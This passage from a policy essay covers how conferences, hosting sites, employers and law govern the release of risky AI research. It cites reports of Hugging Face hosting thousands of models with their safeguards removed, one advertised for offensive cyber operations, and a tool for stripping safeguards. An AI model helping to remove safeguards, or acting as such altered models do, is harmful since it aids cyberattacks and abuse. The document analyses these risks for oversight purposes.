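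The paper's broader impacts statement concludes that the detection method enables no harm that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't already enable. That is reasonable for the method, but it doesn't cover the models trained to test it.

Schwarzer and Niekum also answered "N/A" but withheld adapters and attack strings. Counting only the "N/A" answers would put all three papers in the same category, even though one team had nothing risky to release and the other two had decided what to withhold.

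Other parts of the checklist encourage openness. Authors who contribute a new model should give other researchers some way to use or rebuild it, though they can limit access to registered users. NeurIPS does not let referees reject a paper merely for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. A group can therefore satisfy the reproducibility rules by withholding a harmful model and publishing instructions for rebuilding it, even if this gives little protection against misuse. Controlled access would also satisfy the rules, and would give outsiders less help than published instructions.

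### Does the checklist make authors think about the risk?

In its author handbook, NeurIPS (2026) says it requires the checklist to make research more rigorous and transparent, and to encourage authors to reflect on issues such as research ethics and societal impact. Reading the safeguards question before uploading a model could prompt a researcher to do so. But authors submit the checklist with the finished paper, when they have usually built their models and may already have published them.

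The question also requires very little analysis. Authors don't have to identify who might misuse their material, compare it with the best public substitute, or report any test of what a malicious user could do with it. They could give the same one-line answer whether they spent a minute or a month on these points.

The checklist answers therefore record authors' decisions but not how they reached them, so nobody can tell from the answers whether the checklist changed anyone's mind. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could test this. For example, it could ask a random half of authors to name the best existing substitute for their release, then compare their choices with those of the other half.

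### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company remove a user's content at any time "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a May 2026 record of Hugging Face's content policy, lists other steps, most of them milder: asking the uploader for changes, making the content less prominent, marking it as unsuitable for some audiences, restricting interactions with it, and suspending or closing the account. A research group that loses its account could also lose its harmless models and datasets.

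Anyone can report a model or dataset on Hugging Face. According to its *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion. This might draw attention to a model few people had noticed.

Hugging Face has used its power to remove models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that it had taken down a model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones up. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A Chinese-language summary by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, adds that Hugging Face removed the model in early October and that it was a version of GLM-5.3 openly advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same developer's other unrestricted models stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

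The model's advertising may have mattered more than its capabilities. Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, but a model that answers every request can help with hacking without having been designed for it. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* likewise lists a project's marketing among the factors the company considers when enforcing its rules on AI-generated abuse. A platform could therefore remove a harmful model that a research group describes honestly, but leave up a copy that someone else posted under a bland name.

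People also disagree about how strict a host should be. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing models' safeguards, reportedly attributes most of the demand for the altered models to legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. The researcher Andrew Arditi wants a middle way that lets people study how to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

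Even when a host removes a file, it can't recover copies that users have already downloaded. Hugging Face's terms give every user a permanent, irrevocable licence to use and redistribute public content through the site, and the company doesn't delete other users' copies when someone closes an account. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, another hosting site, announced a ban on models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before removal, and users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to a researcher who wants to appeal, but it also lets others save the files before they are removed.

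A platform that acts without notice may still act too late. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that people downloaded five infected models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that a copy of one was still available on another site. These files contained ordinary malware, which is easier to ban than a model with a harmful tendency because hardly anyone argues that malware should stay up.

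### Who can overrule the author?

Several organisations can stop a release or punish it, but they act at different times and control different things.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Forbid the release or set conditions | Outsiders who rebuild the model |
| Funder | Attach conditions to a grant | Work that someone else pays for |
| Conference | Reject the paper or revoke its publication | Models and papers on other sites |
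| Host | Remove files or close an account | Copies elsewhere |
| Lawmakers and courts | Ban material, punish publishers and order removals | Anonymous uploaders and people in other countries |

An employer is usually in the best position to prevent harm because it can act before anyone else has a copy of the model. Microsoft, for example, reviewed the release plan for *What the Model Cannot See* in advance. A funder can do the same if the grant requires a review. But employers and funders may also have reasons to block research that embarrasses them, so their power to withhold a model does not always improve safety.

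NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its ethics code even after publication. Its penalties include revoking the paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions. It also reminds authors that they must follow the rules of their funders and employers. The penalties seriously threaten an academic career but matter little to someone who doesn't want to publish at a conference. An independent researcher who posts a model without a paper may be bound only by the host's rules and the law.

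Where the law applies, it overrides everyone else, but it leaves many of these decisions to researchers. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices. The law can also protect researchers from hosts. In the European Union, if Hugging Face removes a researcher's model, it must give reasons, and the researcher can take the dispute to a certified independent body.
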